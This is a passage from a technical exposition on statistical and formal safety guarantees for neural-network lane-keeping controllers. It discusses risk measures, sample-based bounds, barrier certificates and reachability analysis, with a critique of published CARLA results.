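$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\inf_{\alpha}\left(\alpha+\frac{E[\max(Z-\alpha,0)]}{1-\beta}\right).$$

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so requiring it to be negative is the stricter test. Another advantage is that the CVaR of a sum of costs never exceeds the sum of their CVaRs, whereas VaR can break this bound. For example, if two independent faults each add 1 m to a cost in 4% of drives, the cost from each fault alone has a $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}$ of zero. But at least one fault occurs in 7.8% of drives, so the VaR of their sum is 1 m.

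Any error introduced by the min and max rules makes the cost too high. Such errors cannot lower VaR, CVaR or the mean, because all three rise or stay the same when every cost rises.

### Upper bounds from recorded drives

With $N$ recorded drives, the observed fraction $\hat F(\alpha)$ of costs at or below $\alpha$ estimates the true probability $F(\alpha)$. Lindemann and colleagues turn it into an upper bound on VaR:

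$$\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}_\beta=\inf\left\{\alpha:\ \hat F(\alpha)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\ \ge\ \beta\right\}.$$

Computing the bound means sorting the costs and counting further up the list than $\beta N$. For 1,000 drives at 99% confidence, the square root is 0.051. The bound on $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.85}$ is therefore the 902nd smallest cost instead of the 850th, and the bound on $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.90}$ is the 952nd.

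This bound follows from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the observed curve $\hat F$ lies within the square-root margin of the true curve $F$ at every $\alpha$ simultaneously. If $\hat F(\alpha)$ minus the margin is at least $\beta$, then $F(\alpha)$ is also at least $\beta$, so VaR can't exceed $\alpha$. Because the inequality covers the whole curve, a team can bound VaR at several levels from one set of drives without splitting $\delta$ among the levels.

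It is worth checking several levels, because paths with similar bounds at one level can differ at another. In a smaller example, Lindemann and colleagues used 15,000 samples to compare six planned robot paths near regions whose positions were uncertain. At level 0.90, three of the paths had nearly the same bound, about −0.25. At 0.975, the bounds for two of them had risen to about −0.09, while the third path's bound was unchanged.

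Bounds on the mean and on CVaR need a limit on how extreme a cost can be, since one enormous cost that happens not to appear in the data could change either average. The CARLA study clips the robustness to lie between $a=-1.25$ and $b=2.25$, a range of 3.5. For the mean, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

on either side of the observed average, which is 0.18 m for 1,000 drives. For CVaR, the study uses a result by Wang and Gao. The upper and lower bounds are

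$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{N(1-\beta)}},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{11\ln(3/\delta)}{N(1-\beta)}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta$ is the CVaR of the recorded costs.

For $\phi_{\text{whole}}$, clipping gives the same value, 1.25 m, to a car 3.5 m from the path and a car 10 m from it. A reported value of 1.25 m therefore means "1.25 m or worse", and the mean and CVaR understate the severity of any drive beyond that point.

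### Four controllers on a double left turn

The study applied these measures to the 1,000 drives of each of its four lane-keeping controllers. Two of them, an imitation controller and a barrier controller, had the full state. The other two, also one of each kind, had partial state, and the barrier controller in that pair relied on camera images.

Four of the five conditions are already familiar: $\phi_{\text{whole}}$, the same limit after ten seconds ($\phi_{\text{late}}$), recovery from errors of more than 1.25 m after ten seconds ($\phi_{\text{rec}}$), and the heading condition. The remaining one concerns the start of the drive:

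$$\phi_{\text{start}} := F_{[0,5]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,(|c_e|\le 1.25).$$

It requires a five-second stretch within 1.25 m of the path, beginning no later than the fifth second.

The table shows the results from Lindemann et al. (2023), the journal version of the study. Each cell contains the share of drives that met the condition, followed by the upper bound on $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.85}$ at 99% confidence. For the bound, lower values are better, and negative ones mean that at least 85% of drives meet the condition.

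| Condition | Imitation, full state | Barrier, full state | Imitation, partial state | Barrier, partial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2.25 m, whole drive | 97.5% / −0.17 | 86.3% / 0.14 | 0.5% / 1.25 | 36.4% / 0.58 |
| Within 2.25 m, after 10 s | 97.5% / −0.17 | 100% / −0.94 | 0.5% / 1.25 | 37.7% / 0.56 |
| Settling at the start | 100% / −0.58 | 99.8% / −0.16 | 42.0% / 1.25 | 83.0% / 0.20 |
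| Recovery after 10 s | 70.3% / 0.09 | 97.4% / −0.02 | 2.6% / 1.25 | 0% / 1.25 |
| Heading correction | 100% / −0.58 | 100% / −0.47 | 24.7% / 1.25 | 50.3% / 0.43 |

The partial-state controllers fail often enough to be rejected without statistical analysis. The imitation version stayed within 2.25 m in only five of 1,000 drives. Its VaR bound equals the clipping value for every condition, so the table doesn't show how far off it went. The camera-based barrier controller did somewhat better but never met the recovery condition.

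The two full-state controllers are harder to rank because the order depends on whether the first ten seconds count. Over the whole drive, the imitation controller has 25 violations and the barrier controller has 137. After ten seconds, the imitation controller still has 25 and the barrier controller has none. Any drive that exceeds the limit after ten seconds also counts as a violation over the whole drive, so the same 25 imitation drives are counted both times.

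Lindemann and colleagues had suspected this from the histogram of costs, which showed a long tail of bad drives for the barrier controller. They attributed the tail to the awkward starts and tested this explanation with the late and starting conditions. Once its car has settled, the barrier controller follows the path much more closely. Its VaR bound of −0.94 m means that at least 85% of drives stay within about 1.31 m of the path from the tenth second on. For the imitation controller, that distance is 2.08 m.

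A drive can meet the starting condition and still go far off the path. At least 135 of the barrier controller's 137 violating drives met it, even though the car was more than 2.25 m off the path at some point in the first ten seconds. The car can swing wide and settle by the fifth second, or stay close for five seconds and then swing wide.

The VaR bounds also show how much some of the counts depend on the exact threshold. The barrier controller's bound of 0.135 m over the whole drive (0.14 in the table) is its 902nd smallest cost, and 863 drives met the condition. At least 39 of the 137 violations were therefore by 13.5 cm or less. Its 97.4% on the recovery condition is also sensitive to the threshold, because roughly 70 of the successful drives met the condition by 1.5 cm or less.

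Which controller is safer depends on how a car will use it. A lane keeper that often takes over from a driver when the car is poorly positioned must drive well in the first ten seconds, which favours the imitation controller. One that runs for an hour after each start spends nearly all its time in the settled phase. However, the study tested only one double turn, so it provides little evidence about an hour of driving.

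### Where the mean and the tail disagree

The study also printed upper bounds on the mean cost and on $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}$. They are shown here for the two full-state controllers.

| Condition | Mean, imitation | Mean, barrier | VaR at 0.95, imitation | VaR at 0.95, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2.25 m, whole drive | −0.248 | −0.375 | 0.462 | 1.125 |
| Within 2.25 m, after 10 s | −0.254 | −0.810 | 0.462 | −0.794 |
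| Settling at the start | −0.652 | −0.297 | −0.324 | 0.063 |
| Recovery after 10 s | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.055 |
| Heading correction | −0.517 | −0.553 | −0.130 | −0.320 |

Over the whole drive, the barrier controller has a lower mean cost than the imitation controller, but its higher VaR means that its bad drives are worse. Subtracting the 0.18 m margin from the bounds recovers the observed means, which correspond to an average peak error of 1.69 m for the barrier controller and 1.82 m for the imitation controller. Lindemann and colleagues preferred the imitation controller for this condition because of its lower tail risk.

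More strikingly, the two controllers have almost identical means on the recovery condition, although the imitation controller fails in 29.7% of drives and the barrier controller in 2.6%. An average can hide such a difference because good drives offset failures. This is rarely desirable for a safety condition, since an extra half metre of margin in one drive does not make up for leaving the lane in another.

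These bounds do not establish that the barrier controller has the lower mean cost over the whole drive. The interval for the mean is −0.736 to −0.375 m for the barrier controller and −0.610 to −0.248 m for the imitation controller, so the two overlap. Hoeffding's inequality allows for costs scattered across the full 3.5 m range, and intervals based on the observed spread would probably not overlap. At level 0.85, the VaR interval is −0.258 to −0.168 m for the imitation controller and −0.125 to 0.135 m for the barrier controller. These intervals are already separate, so the evidence for a difference is stronger in the tail than in the mean.

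### The printed bounds at level 0.95

The VaR figures at level 0.95 do not follow from the formula in the study. With 1,000 drives and $\delta=0.01$,

$$0.95+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2000}}=0.95+0.0515=1.0015,$$

so the formula requires a cost that at least 100.15% of the recorded drives do not exceed. No such cost exists. The paper defines the infimum of an empty set as infinity, which makes the upper bound infinite for every controller and every condition. A finite bound at this level needs at least 1,060 drives, and with exactly 1,060 it equals the largest recorded cost.

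The 2022 preprint nonetheless reports finite values. The journal version, Lindemann et al., has the same formula, number of drives and finite values. The bounds at 0.85 and 0.90 are unaffected, because they require levels of 0.9015 and 0.9515, both below 1. The robot example is also unaffected, since 15,000 samples are plenty even for level 0.975.

The barrier controller's printed bound suggests where the finite figures came from. The bound is positive, at 0.063 m, but the controller broke the starting condition in only two of its 1,000 drives, and only those two can have a positive cost. The simplest explanation is that the software returned the largest recorded cost when the required level exceeded 1, although the paper does not confirm this.

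If that is what happened, the printed figures are valid upper bounds, but not for the stated reason. The largest of $N$ recorded costs falls below $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ only if every cost does, which has a probability of at most $\beta^N$. At level 0.95, 90 drives are enough for 99% confidence. Akella and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a four-legged robot that avoided randomly placed obstacles in all 50 trials, which supports a success probability of at least 90% with about 99.5% confidence. For two other robot controllers, they computed a bound at level 0.99 from 300 trials each, and the bounds held when they ran 20,000 more trials to estimate the true value.

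However, the worst of 1,000 drives is a poor substitute for the 95th percentile. Comparing two controllers by their worst drives uses only one drive from each, so repeating the experiment could easily change which one ranks higher.

The existing data give a better bound. The exact binomial calculation used for violation counts also works for any single quantile. For the 0.95 quantile, with 1,000 drives and 99% confidence, the upper bound is the 966th smallest cost. The imitation controller met the whole-drive condition in 975 drives, so its 966th smallest cost is at most zero. So, with 99% confidence, at least 95% of its drives stay within 2.25 m. A reader would conclude from the printed bound of 0.462 m that they don't.

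This agrees with the 3.9% bound for 25 violations. It also strengthens the study's case for choosing the imitation controller when the whole drive is considered, because the barrier controller's 137 violations are far too many for a true rate of 5%.

### Why the CVaR interval is so wide

CVaR is the measure best suited to the question of how bad the worst drives are, but the study could say almost nothing about it. For level 0.85 and 1,000 drives, the upper margin is

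$$3.5\sqrt{\frac{5\ln 300}{150}}\approx 1.53\ \text{m},$$

and the lower margin, with 11 in place of 5, is 2.26 m. Together they make an interval 3.79 m wide, for a quantity that clipping confines to a range of 3.5 m.

The observed CVaR over the whole drive was about −0.09 m for the imitation controller and 0.29 m for the barrier controller. Adding the margin gives the reported upper bounds of 1.436 and 1.818 m. Both exceed 1.25 m, the largest value that clipping allows, so neither bound rules out any possible CVaR. Lindemann and colleagues call the estimate very conservative, say that a tighter one needs more data, and drop CVaR for the other four conditions.

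Adding more drives would reduce the upper margin only slowly. The denominator is $N(1-\beta)=150$ instead of 1,000 because only the worst 15% of drives contribute to the average. Reducing the margin to 10 cm would take about 233,000 drives, or three times as many at level 0.95.

A calculation based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality makes much better use of the same 1,000 drives. The inequality limits how far the recorded costs can understate the probability of high costs, here to 5.15 percentage points. The most pessimistic distribution within this limit puts all of that probability at the maximum cost of 1.25 m. Its CVaR is the average cost of the worst 15% of drives after the mildest third or so of them (5.15 percentage points) are replaced with drives that cost 1.25 m. From the printed figures, this gives an upper bound of about 0.4 m for the imitation controller and 0.7 m for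 the barrier controller. Both bounds are well above the observed values but still informative.

### How later work used the study

Later work used the drives on this turn to test methods for predicting violations at run time. Cleaveland and colleagues used the same risk measures to bound how much risk can change between two similar systems. Akella and colleagues use the CARLA study as their example of risk-aware verification for lane keeping. They keep the two full-state controllers, drop the recovery condition, and repeat the finite bounds at level 0.95 in their table.

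The survey also describes 2.25 m as an empirical threshold indicating that the car stays in its lane, but the threshold comes from the expert's driving, which does not support so strong a claim. The survey's formal definition of VaR uses $1-\beta$ where the study uses $\beta$, so the worst 5% of drives correspond to level 0.05 under the survey's definition. The survey's lane-keeping table nevertheless keeps the study's label of 0.95.

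The survey uses the heading condition to show what risk measures add to satisfaction rates. Both full-state controllers met the condition in every drive, but the survey ranks the barrier controller as less risky because its bound at level 0.95 is −0.32, compared with −0.13 for the imitation controller. The example is weak because the imitation controller ranks as less risky at levels 0.85 and 0.90, where the formula does give finite bounds, and because the condition's mixed units make any ranking by size doubtful.

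## Guarantees that rest on a certificate or a model built from data

Every bound so far comes from counting whole drives or ranking them by a numerical score. Engineers can also use data to build a certificate function or a simplified model of the car, then use it to prove safety. Such a proof can cover every starting position in a region, whereas counting covers only the average over the starting positions that the experimenters sampled. The proof requires assumptions that counting does not, such as a limit on how abruptly the car's behaviour changes between neighbouring states.

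### Barrier certificates fitted to samples

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that assigns low numbers to the states where the car starts and high numbers to the states it must not enter. (The barrier functions in two of the CARLA controllers had the opposite sign, and their purpose was to choose the steering.) Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, work with a random system $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,w_t)$ and look for a non-negative $B$ that satisfies

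$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x)&\le 1 &&\text{at every starting state},\\
B(x)&\ge \lambda &&\text{at every unsafe state},\\
E[B(f(x,w))\mid x]&\le B(x)+c &&\text{at every state},
\end{aligned}
$$

for some $\lambda>1$ and $c\ge 0$. On the way to an unsafe state, $B$ has to climb from at most 1 to at least $\lambda$, but on average it rises by no more than $c$ per step. After $H$ steps its average is therefore at most $1+cH$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with that average reaches $\lambda$ with a probability of at most $(1+cH)/\lambda$, so

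$$P(\text{no unsafe state within } H \text{ steps})\;\ge\; 1-\frac{1+cH}{\lambda}.$$

The argument also covers a car that enters an unsafe state early and later leaves it. If we treat the car as frozen at the moment of entry, its $B$ stays at $\lambda$ or more, and the limit on the average still holds.

With a known $f$ and a known noise distribution, one could search for $B$ directly. Salamati and colleagues assume that both are unknown. They take $B$ to be a polynomial, which leaves only its coefficients to find, but the growth condition still has to hold at infinitely many states and contains an average that nobody can calculate without $f$. The scenario approach replaces both with samples. It draws $N$ states from the whole region, runs the system for one step from each of them $\hat N$ times with new noise, and averages $B$ over the outcomes. Then it solves

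$$\min K\quad\text{such that}\quad g_j(x_i)\le K\ \text{ for every condition } j \text{ and every sampled state } x_i,$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the amount by which condition $j$ fails at $x$. One of the conditions sets the target, $(1+cH)/\lambda\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest acceptable probability of a violation. If the optimum $K^*$ is negative, all conditions hold at the sampled states with a margin of $|K^*|$. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it even with millions of constraints.

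The procedure's confidence level accounts for two sampling errors. An average over $\hat N$ noise draws may differ from the true average, so the growth condition includes an allowance for the error, and Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability $\beta_s$ that the error exceeds this allowance. The sampled states may also miss places where a condition fails. By scenario theory, the solution violates its constraints on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region, except with a small probability $\beta$. The conditions apply to three different parts of the region, so the paper counts $\beta$ three times, which gives a total confidence of $1-3\beta-\beta_s$.

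The conditions have to hold at every state, so even a small fraction of bad states would invalidate the proof. The last step therefore uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which bounds how fast the $g_j$ change across states. The radius $r$ is large enough that a ball of this radius around any state fills more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region. Each ball then contains at least one state where the constraints hold, so each $g_j$ is at most $K^*+Lr$ at the centre. If $K^*+Lr\le 0$, the conditions hold at every state.

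### A lane-keeping proof for 0.3 seconds

Salamati and colleagues applied this to a simulated BMW 320i that travels at 5 m/s and starts within 0.5 m of the centre line. The unsafe zones begin 6 m to either side of the line, and each step lasts 0.1 s. They sampled 6 million states with 3,000 noise draws each, or 18 billion simulated steps, and obtained $K^*=-0.452$. With that many samples, $\varepsilon$ is 3.4 in a million and $r$ is 0.044. At $L=10$ the term $Lr$ is 0.44, just small enough to keep $K^*+Lr$ below zero. The car therefore avoids the unsafe zones for three steps, or 0.3 s, with a probability of at least 0.80 and a confidence of 90%.

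The car travels 1.5 m in 0.3 s. Even if it pointed straight at the unsafe zone, it would need another 4 m to get there, and the noise shifts it by only a couple of centimetres. The true probability of safety is practically 1, so the certified probability is almost 20 percentage points too low.

The example also has no lane-keeping controller. The steering angle is fixed at 5 degrees, so the car drives in a circle with a radius of about 32 m and enters the unsafe zone after roughly 3.5 to 4 seconds. The certificate is correct, but its 0.3 s horizon ends well before then. A trained network could replace the fixed angle, since the method treats the car and its controller together as $f$, but a certificate with the same horizon would show little about how well the network keeps the lane. The network might be making a constant steering error that takes seconds to carry the car out of its lane.

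Increasing $H$ in the formula is not enough to extend the horizon. With $\lambda=14.04$ and $c=0.57$, the certificate's bound falls from 0.81 after three steps to zero after 23. The growth condition also covers only headings within 0.05 radians of straight ahead, and the turning car reaches that limit after about three steps. A proof for a longer horizon would need samples from a larger region.

The stated 90% confidence does not account for two weaknesses in the argument. Salamati and colleagues estimate $L$ from the steepest changes in the data, so it is not a guaranteed upper limit, and an underestimate of 3% would be enough to break the condition $K^*+Lr\le0$. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to the noise average at only one state, but the programme needs accurate averages at all 6 million. With an error chance of 0.005 for each, the inequality alone would allow about 30,000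 inaccurate averages.

Neither weakness invalidates this certificate. The paper gives the equations of the simulated car, so a reader can test the function directly, which would be impossible for a real system with unknown equations. The function is close to a parabola in the sideways position $y$, $B\approx 0.39y^2+0.45$, which equals 0.55 at the edge of the starting region and 14.5 where the unsafe zone begins. Its average rise per step is at most about 0.26, less than half of what the growth condition allows.

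Counting safe drives takes far less data than the certificate to reach the same probability and confidence. Eleven drives of 0.3 s without a violation are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that at least 80% of such drives are safe. But this result is an average over starting states, whereas the certificate's guarantee holds for each starting state in the region. The certificate also requires placing the car in any state and repeating the same step thousands of times, which is possible in a simulator but not with recordings of ordinary driving.

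The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables, because the samples have to fill the whole region. Halving the radius $r$ takes about eight times as many samples with three variables and 32 times as many with five, the number in the full state of the CARLA lane keepers. Certifying a higher safety probability also takes more samples. In another example from the same paper, the design of a heating controller, 1.5 million samples were enough to certify a safety probability of 0.80, but 3 million were not enough for 0.90.

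### An interval model of camera errors

The lane-keeping certificate has only three state variables, whereas a camera-based controller receives an image that depends on light, weather and the scene as well as on the car's position. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) handles this by measuring how often the vision system makes errors of various sizes. It assumes that the control rule and the car's dynamics are known and deterministic, so the vision system's state estimate is the only source of randomness.

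The method divides the continuous state space into cells and records, from sample drives, how often the system moves from one cell to another. A finite dataset can't determine the transition probabilities exactly, so the model stores a confidence interval for each. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each probability may lie anywhere within its interval. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of a stated event in such a model, then searches the intervals for the most unfavourable values.

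An invented lane-keeping example with three cells illustrates the calculation. The cells are the centre of the lane, its edge, and everything outside the lane. Each step lasts 0.1 s, and a car that makes none of the listed moves stays in its cell.

| From | To | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| centre | edge | 1% to 3% |
| edge | outside | 2% to 6% |
| edge | centre | 50% to 70% |

Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest possible probability of leaving the lane within $k$ steps from cell $s$. The model checker computes it backwards from the end of the drive:

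$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_k(s'),$$

where $p$ ranges over all probabilities that the intervals allow. $V_0$ is 1 outside the lane and 0 elsewhere. With one step left, a car at the edge has a worst-case probability of 6%. With two steps left, a car in the centre has 3% of 6%, or 0.18%. After 100 steps, or ten seconds, the figure for a car that starts in the centre is 26%. The most favourable values in the same intervals give 2.7%. Intervals that look narrow for one step thus leave a tenfold uncertainty about a ten-second drive, and only more data can narrow it.

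The guarantee has two error terms. The first, $\alpha$, bounds the chance that the dataset is unrepresentative, so that some true probability lies outside its interval. If all the intervals are right, the chance that a drive breaks the specification is at most $\beta$, the worst case computed by the model checker. Together they give the statement "with confidence $1-\alpha$, a drive is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$", which has the same form as a binomial bound. Averaged over datasets and drives, the chance of a violation is at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\beta$, or 6.9% for $\alpha=5\%$ and $\beta=2\%$. This combined figure does not show that a bad dataset affects every later drive with that controller.

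Peper and colleagues add a third term, $\gamma$, for use in a new environment. They collect further drives there, combine them with a prior belief about the transition probabilities, and compute the probability $1-\gamma$ that the new system lies within the old intervals. If it does, the old bound $\beta$ applies to it. The term $\alpha$ drops out because it no longer matters whether the intervals were right for the original environment. Unlike the confidence level $1-\alpha$, $1-\gamma$ is a degree of belief and depends on the prior.

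The case studies are a synthetic waypoint-following task and a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, so the method has no lane-keeping result yet. The model draws the state of the environment anew at every step. That assumption would need close checking for a lane keeper, because low sun or a dirty lens affects the camera for many steps in a row. A series of errors on the same side is far more dangerous than the same number scattered at random, and transition frequencies alone do not distinguish the two.

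### Checking every image that a generator can produce

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a second network, an image generator $g(s,z)$, to produce the camera view for a car in state $s$. The ten components of the vector $z$ represent everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and road texture. Replacing the camera with a generator goes back to work by Sydney Katz and colleagues in 2022. If the generator can imitate every real image closely enough, a proof that covers all values of $z$ also covers all real images, so the method doesn't need to assign probabilities to images.

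The proof uses reachability analysis, which computes the set of all states the car could be in after each step. From a single starting state, the program α,β-CROWN bounds the steering that the controller could output for any $z$. The known equations of the car convert this range of steering into a range of states after one step. The calculation repeats for $K$ steps, and the starting state passes if none of the resulting sets touches the unsafe region. Because $z$ may take any value at every step, the proof also covers bad light that lasts for the whole drive.

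Doing this for all possible starts at once would take too much computation, so Ma and colleagues sample them. If $V$ of $N$ random starts pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound, based on the fraction $V/N$, on the probability that the car stays safe for $K$ steps. They call this semi-probabilistic because the starting state is random while the images are a worst case. With the 2,000 starts in the experiments and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.030. If every start passes, the bound is therefore 97.0%, while the exact binomial calculation would give 99.85%.

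For the CARLA experiment, Ma and colleagues trained the generator on 20,000 pairs of states and images from several towns and weather conditions. The images are greyscale and measure 8 by 16 pixels. The car counts as safe while it is within 1.0 m of the lane centre, compared with 2.25 m in the 2022 study. The controller first learned from a PID controller, then had further training that rewards narrow reachable sets. According to the paper, this gave significantly higher safety bounds than three other training methods, and the controller still followed the lane well in 200-step test drives from 100 random starts.

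A second experiment used a one-tenth-scale F1Tenth car in a miniature city. The researchers adapted the CARLA generator using 400 photographs they had labelled by hand. The proven bounds were again higher than those of the other training methods. The limit was also 1.0 m, and if that was measured on the miniature road, it corresponds to 10 m at full size, which is several lanes away.

The guarantee depends on the generator, because the theorem requires that for every state and every real scene some $z$ reproduces the image to within a fixed error. Ma and colleagues tested this on held-out images by searching for the best $z$ for each, and found that the average error was small and shrank as $z$ gained components. A small average error doesn't show that every image meets the requirement, because the generator could fit thousands of ordinary scenes well and still be far off on one with glare.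 The CARLA training data also stop 0.8 m from the lane centre, but the proof relies on the generator up to 1.0 m, so the generator has to extrapolate in the last 20 cm before a violation.

The images are kept small to limit computation. In an earlier version of the work, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a large generator and then a smaller one to imitate it, because verifying with the smaller network took much less computation. Each such simplification also makes the generator's images less like the real camera's, so the assumption about image error has to allow for a larger difference.

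The other limit is the horizon, the number of steps the calculation can cover. If a tool calculates the range of steering first and then passes it to the equations of the car, it loses track of which steering belongs to which state. Suppose a controller halves the car's sideways error at every step. A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.5 m after one step and within about 3 cm after five. A naive calculation allows any position between −1 and 1 m to combine with any correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so its range is ±1.5 m after one step and ±7.6 m after five. Modern tools track many of these dependencies, but some of the growth remains, and after enough steps the computed range touches the unsafe region even if the car drives perfectly.

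### Reachability with a learned model of the car

The image-generator method still needs the car's equations. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does not, but it assumes that the controller receives the exact state instead of images. It trains a network to predict the next state and applies the network repeatedly to predict a whole drive. Conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, then gives a margin $\eta_t$ for each step. The predicted path and its margins form a tube, and a starting state passes if its tube never touches the unsafe region.

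The lane-following test uses a simulated car with three state variables: sideways position, heading and speed. It starts up to 0.35 m from the lane centre and up to 22.5 degrees askew, and it has to remain within 0.7 m of the centre and 45 degrees of the lane direction. The researchers set the margins from 1,000 calibration drives so that a whole drive stays inside its tube with 90% probability. They then checked the tubes of 2,000 new drives. Their theorem combines the results as

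$$P(\text{safe})\;\ge\;\left(\frac VN-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ for the tubes and $\delta=0.05$ for the sample of starts. If all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is 82.9%.

The theorem assumes that the tube contains the drive with 90% probability from each start. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over the starts, so drives from difficult starts may leave their tubes much more often. A drive can be unsafe only if its tube touches the unsafe region or the drive leaves its tube, so the probability of an unsafe drive is at most the sum of these two probabilities. The theorem should therefore subtract $\alpha$ rather than multiply by $1-\alpha$. It should also state $1-\delta$ separately, as the confidence in the sample. After both changes, the best possible result is a safety probability of 87.0% with 95% confidence. Subtracting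 $\alpha$ lowers the bound more when fewer starts pass: if the term in brackets is 50%, subtracting leaves 40%, while multiplying leaves 45%.

The length of drive that the guarantee can cover depends on how the method allocates the 10%. One version divides it equally among the steps. With 1,000 calibration drives, this works for at most 100 steps, or 5 s at the lane-following test's step length of 0.05 s, because on a longer drive each step's share is too small for the data to yield a finite margin. The other version derives one margin for the whole drive and has no such limit, but longer drives still produce larger prediction errors and wider tubes. On a cart-pole balancing task with the same step length, the guarantee remained strong through 50 steps, or 2.5 s, while none of the controllers trained by other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

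This is an inefficient way to find out how often a finished controller fails. The 1,000 calibration drives are themselves recordings of the controller, and if none contained a violation, the exact binomial bound would be 99.7% safety at 95% confidence without a learned model. The tubes are more useful during training, because the distance between a tube and the unsafe region gives the optimiser a direction in which to adjust the network, which a count of violations does not. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues include that distance in the training objective, and they report that the resulting controllers had the best verified safety in nearly all their tests. The few other controllers that matched them were drone controllers that had learned to hover in place.

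### Exact reachability for small networks

Reachability analysis can work without data when the network is small and the car's equations are known. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Each neuron divides the possible inputs along a straight boundary, and between the boundaries the whole network is a linear formula. A layer of 20 such neurons, the size of the smallest networks in the CARLA study, divides the plane of cross-track and orientation errors into at most 211 pieces. A program can go through every piece and calculate the exact steering output for the states in it.

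If the car's equations are linear too, the set of reachable states after a step can also be computed exactly. But a real lane keeper's equation for sideways drift contains a sine, so the program has to enclose the curve between simpler shapes, which adds a small error at every step. The number of pieces also grows. Each of the 211 may split into 211 more at the next step, and with five inputs instead of two, the network alone can have up to 21,700 pieces. The method cannot handle camera images at any realistic resolution. Ma and colleagues found that a training method that has to verify the controller on all possible inputs failed entirely on drone images of 64 by 64 pixels.

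When the calculation succeeds, the result is stronger than any that samples can provide. It holds for every start in a region and every disturbance within a stated limit, with no confidence level attached, and it can hold for a drive of any length. Suppose the controller that removes half of the sideways error at every step faces disturbances that push the car by up to 0.1 m each time. A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.6 m after one step. Since this range lies inside the starting range, the same argument applies at every later step, and the car never gets more than 1 m from the centre.

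The methods differ in which uncertainties they treat as a worst case and which they average over.

| Method | Starting state | Disturbances, images or model error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting drives | average | average |
| Barrier certificate from samples | every start | average over the noise |
| Interval Markov decision process | as set in the model | average, with the least favourable probabilities |
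| Semi-probabilistic verification | average | every image the generator can produce |
| Conformal reachability | average | average over prediction errors |
| Exact reachability | every start | every disturbance within the limit |

The limit on disturbances matters because normally distributed noise has no limit. A team can set the limit at five standard deviations, for example, and prove safety for all noise within it. The noise exceeds this limit about once in 1.7 million steps, so the chance of exceeding it during a 1,000-step drive is 0.06%. The guarantee is then probabilistic again, but the probability comes from the noise model rather than from a sample of drives.

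Exact reachability analysis of the two-line bicycle model would not settle whether the four CARLA controllers are safe in CARLA, because the simulator calculates tyres, suspension and steering in far more detail. No one has the simulator's behaviour in a form that a reachability program could process, but a thousand drives in the simulator include the effects of those details.

A failed proof means different things for different methods. If an exact calculation shows that the car can leave the lane, it also gives a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that an engineer can replay. If a tube touches the unsafe region or no polynomial certificate exists, the controller may be faulty or the approximation may be too coarse, and the engineer has to run test drives to find out which.

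## What an offline guarantee says about a single drive

A lane-keeping controller can pass its test and then violate the same specification the next day, on the same turn in the same simulator, even if nothing has changed. A guarantee that at most 1% of drives violate the specification still allows one drive in a hundred to do so, and it doesn't identify which one.

The offline probability of 0.5 for Lindemann and colleagues' random curves remains correct for the next curve, even when the first 100 steps of the current one already allow a much more confident answer about that curve.

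Someone who knew a simulated drive's starting state and every noise value in advance could compute the whole drive, so for them the probability of a violation would be 0 or 1. The probability for a single drive therefore depends on the group of drives, or reference class, we put it in.

### The drives that a bound covers

The reference class in the CARLA study covers only one double left turn, one speed, one spread of starting positions and one kind of steering noise. Each bound also applies to only one specification and one recording length. A bound for these drives does not cover a sharper turn, or the same turn at 40 km/h.

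Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this point about software in general. A program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is. Anyone who wanted to scale the full-state imitation controller's 2.5% violation rate to a different road would face the same problem.

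The full-state barrier controller left the 2.25 m band in 13.7% of its drives, always within the first ten seconds. Converting this into a rate per hour would be misleading even if the road stayed the same, because an hour with thirty starts would produce far more violations than an hour with one. A rate per start is more suitable. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight for flight-control software for a similar reason, since its failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

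The failure rate for a single turn is not enough to calculate the chance of failure over a whole drive. If the imitation controller fails in 2.5% of turns, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns would be 22% if the turns were independent. But on a real road, the car starts the second turn wherever it ended the first, not at a new random position from the test's starting range, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

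### Two groups behind one average

Even within the reference class, the average may describe almost none of the drives. Suppose a controller's drives fall into two groups depending on where the car starts.

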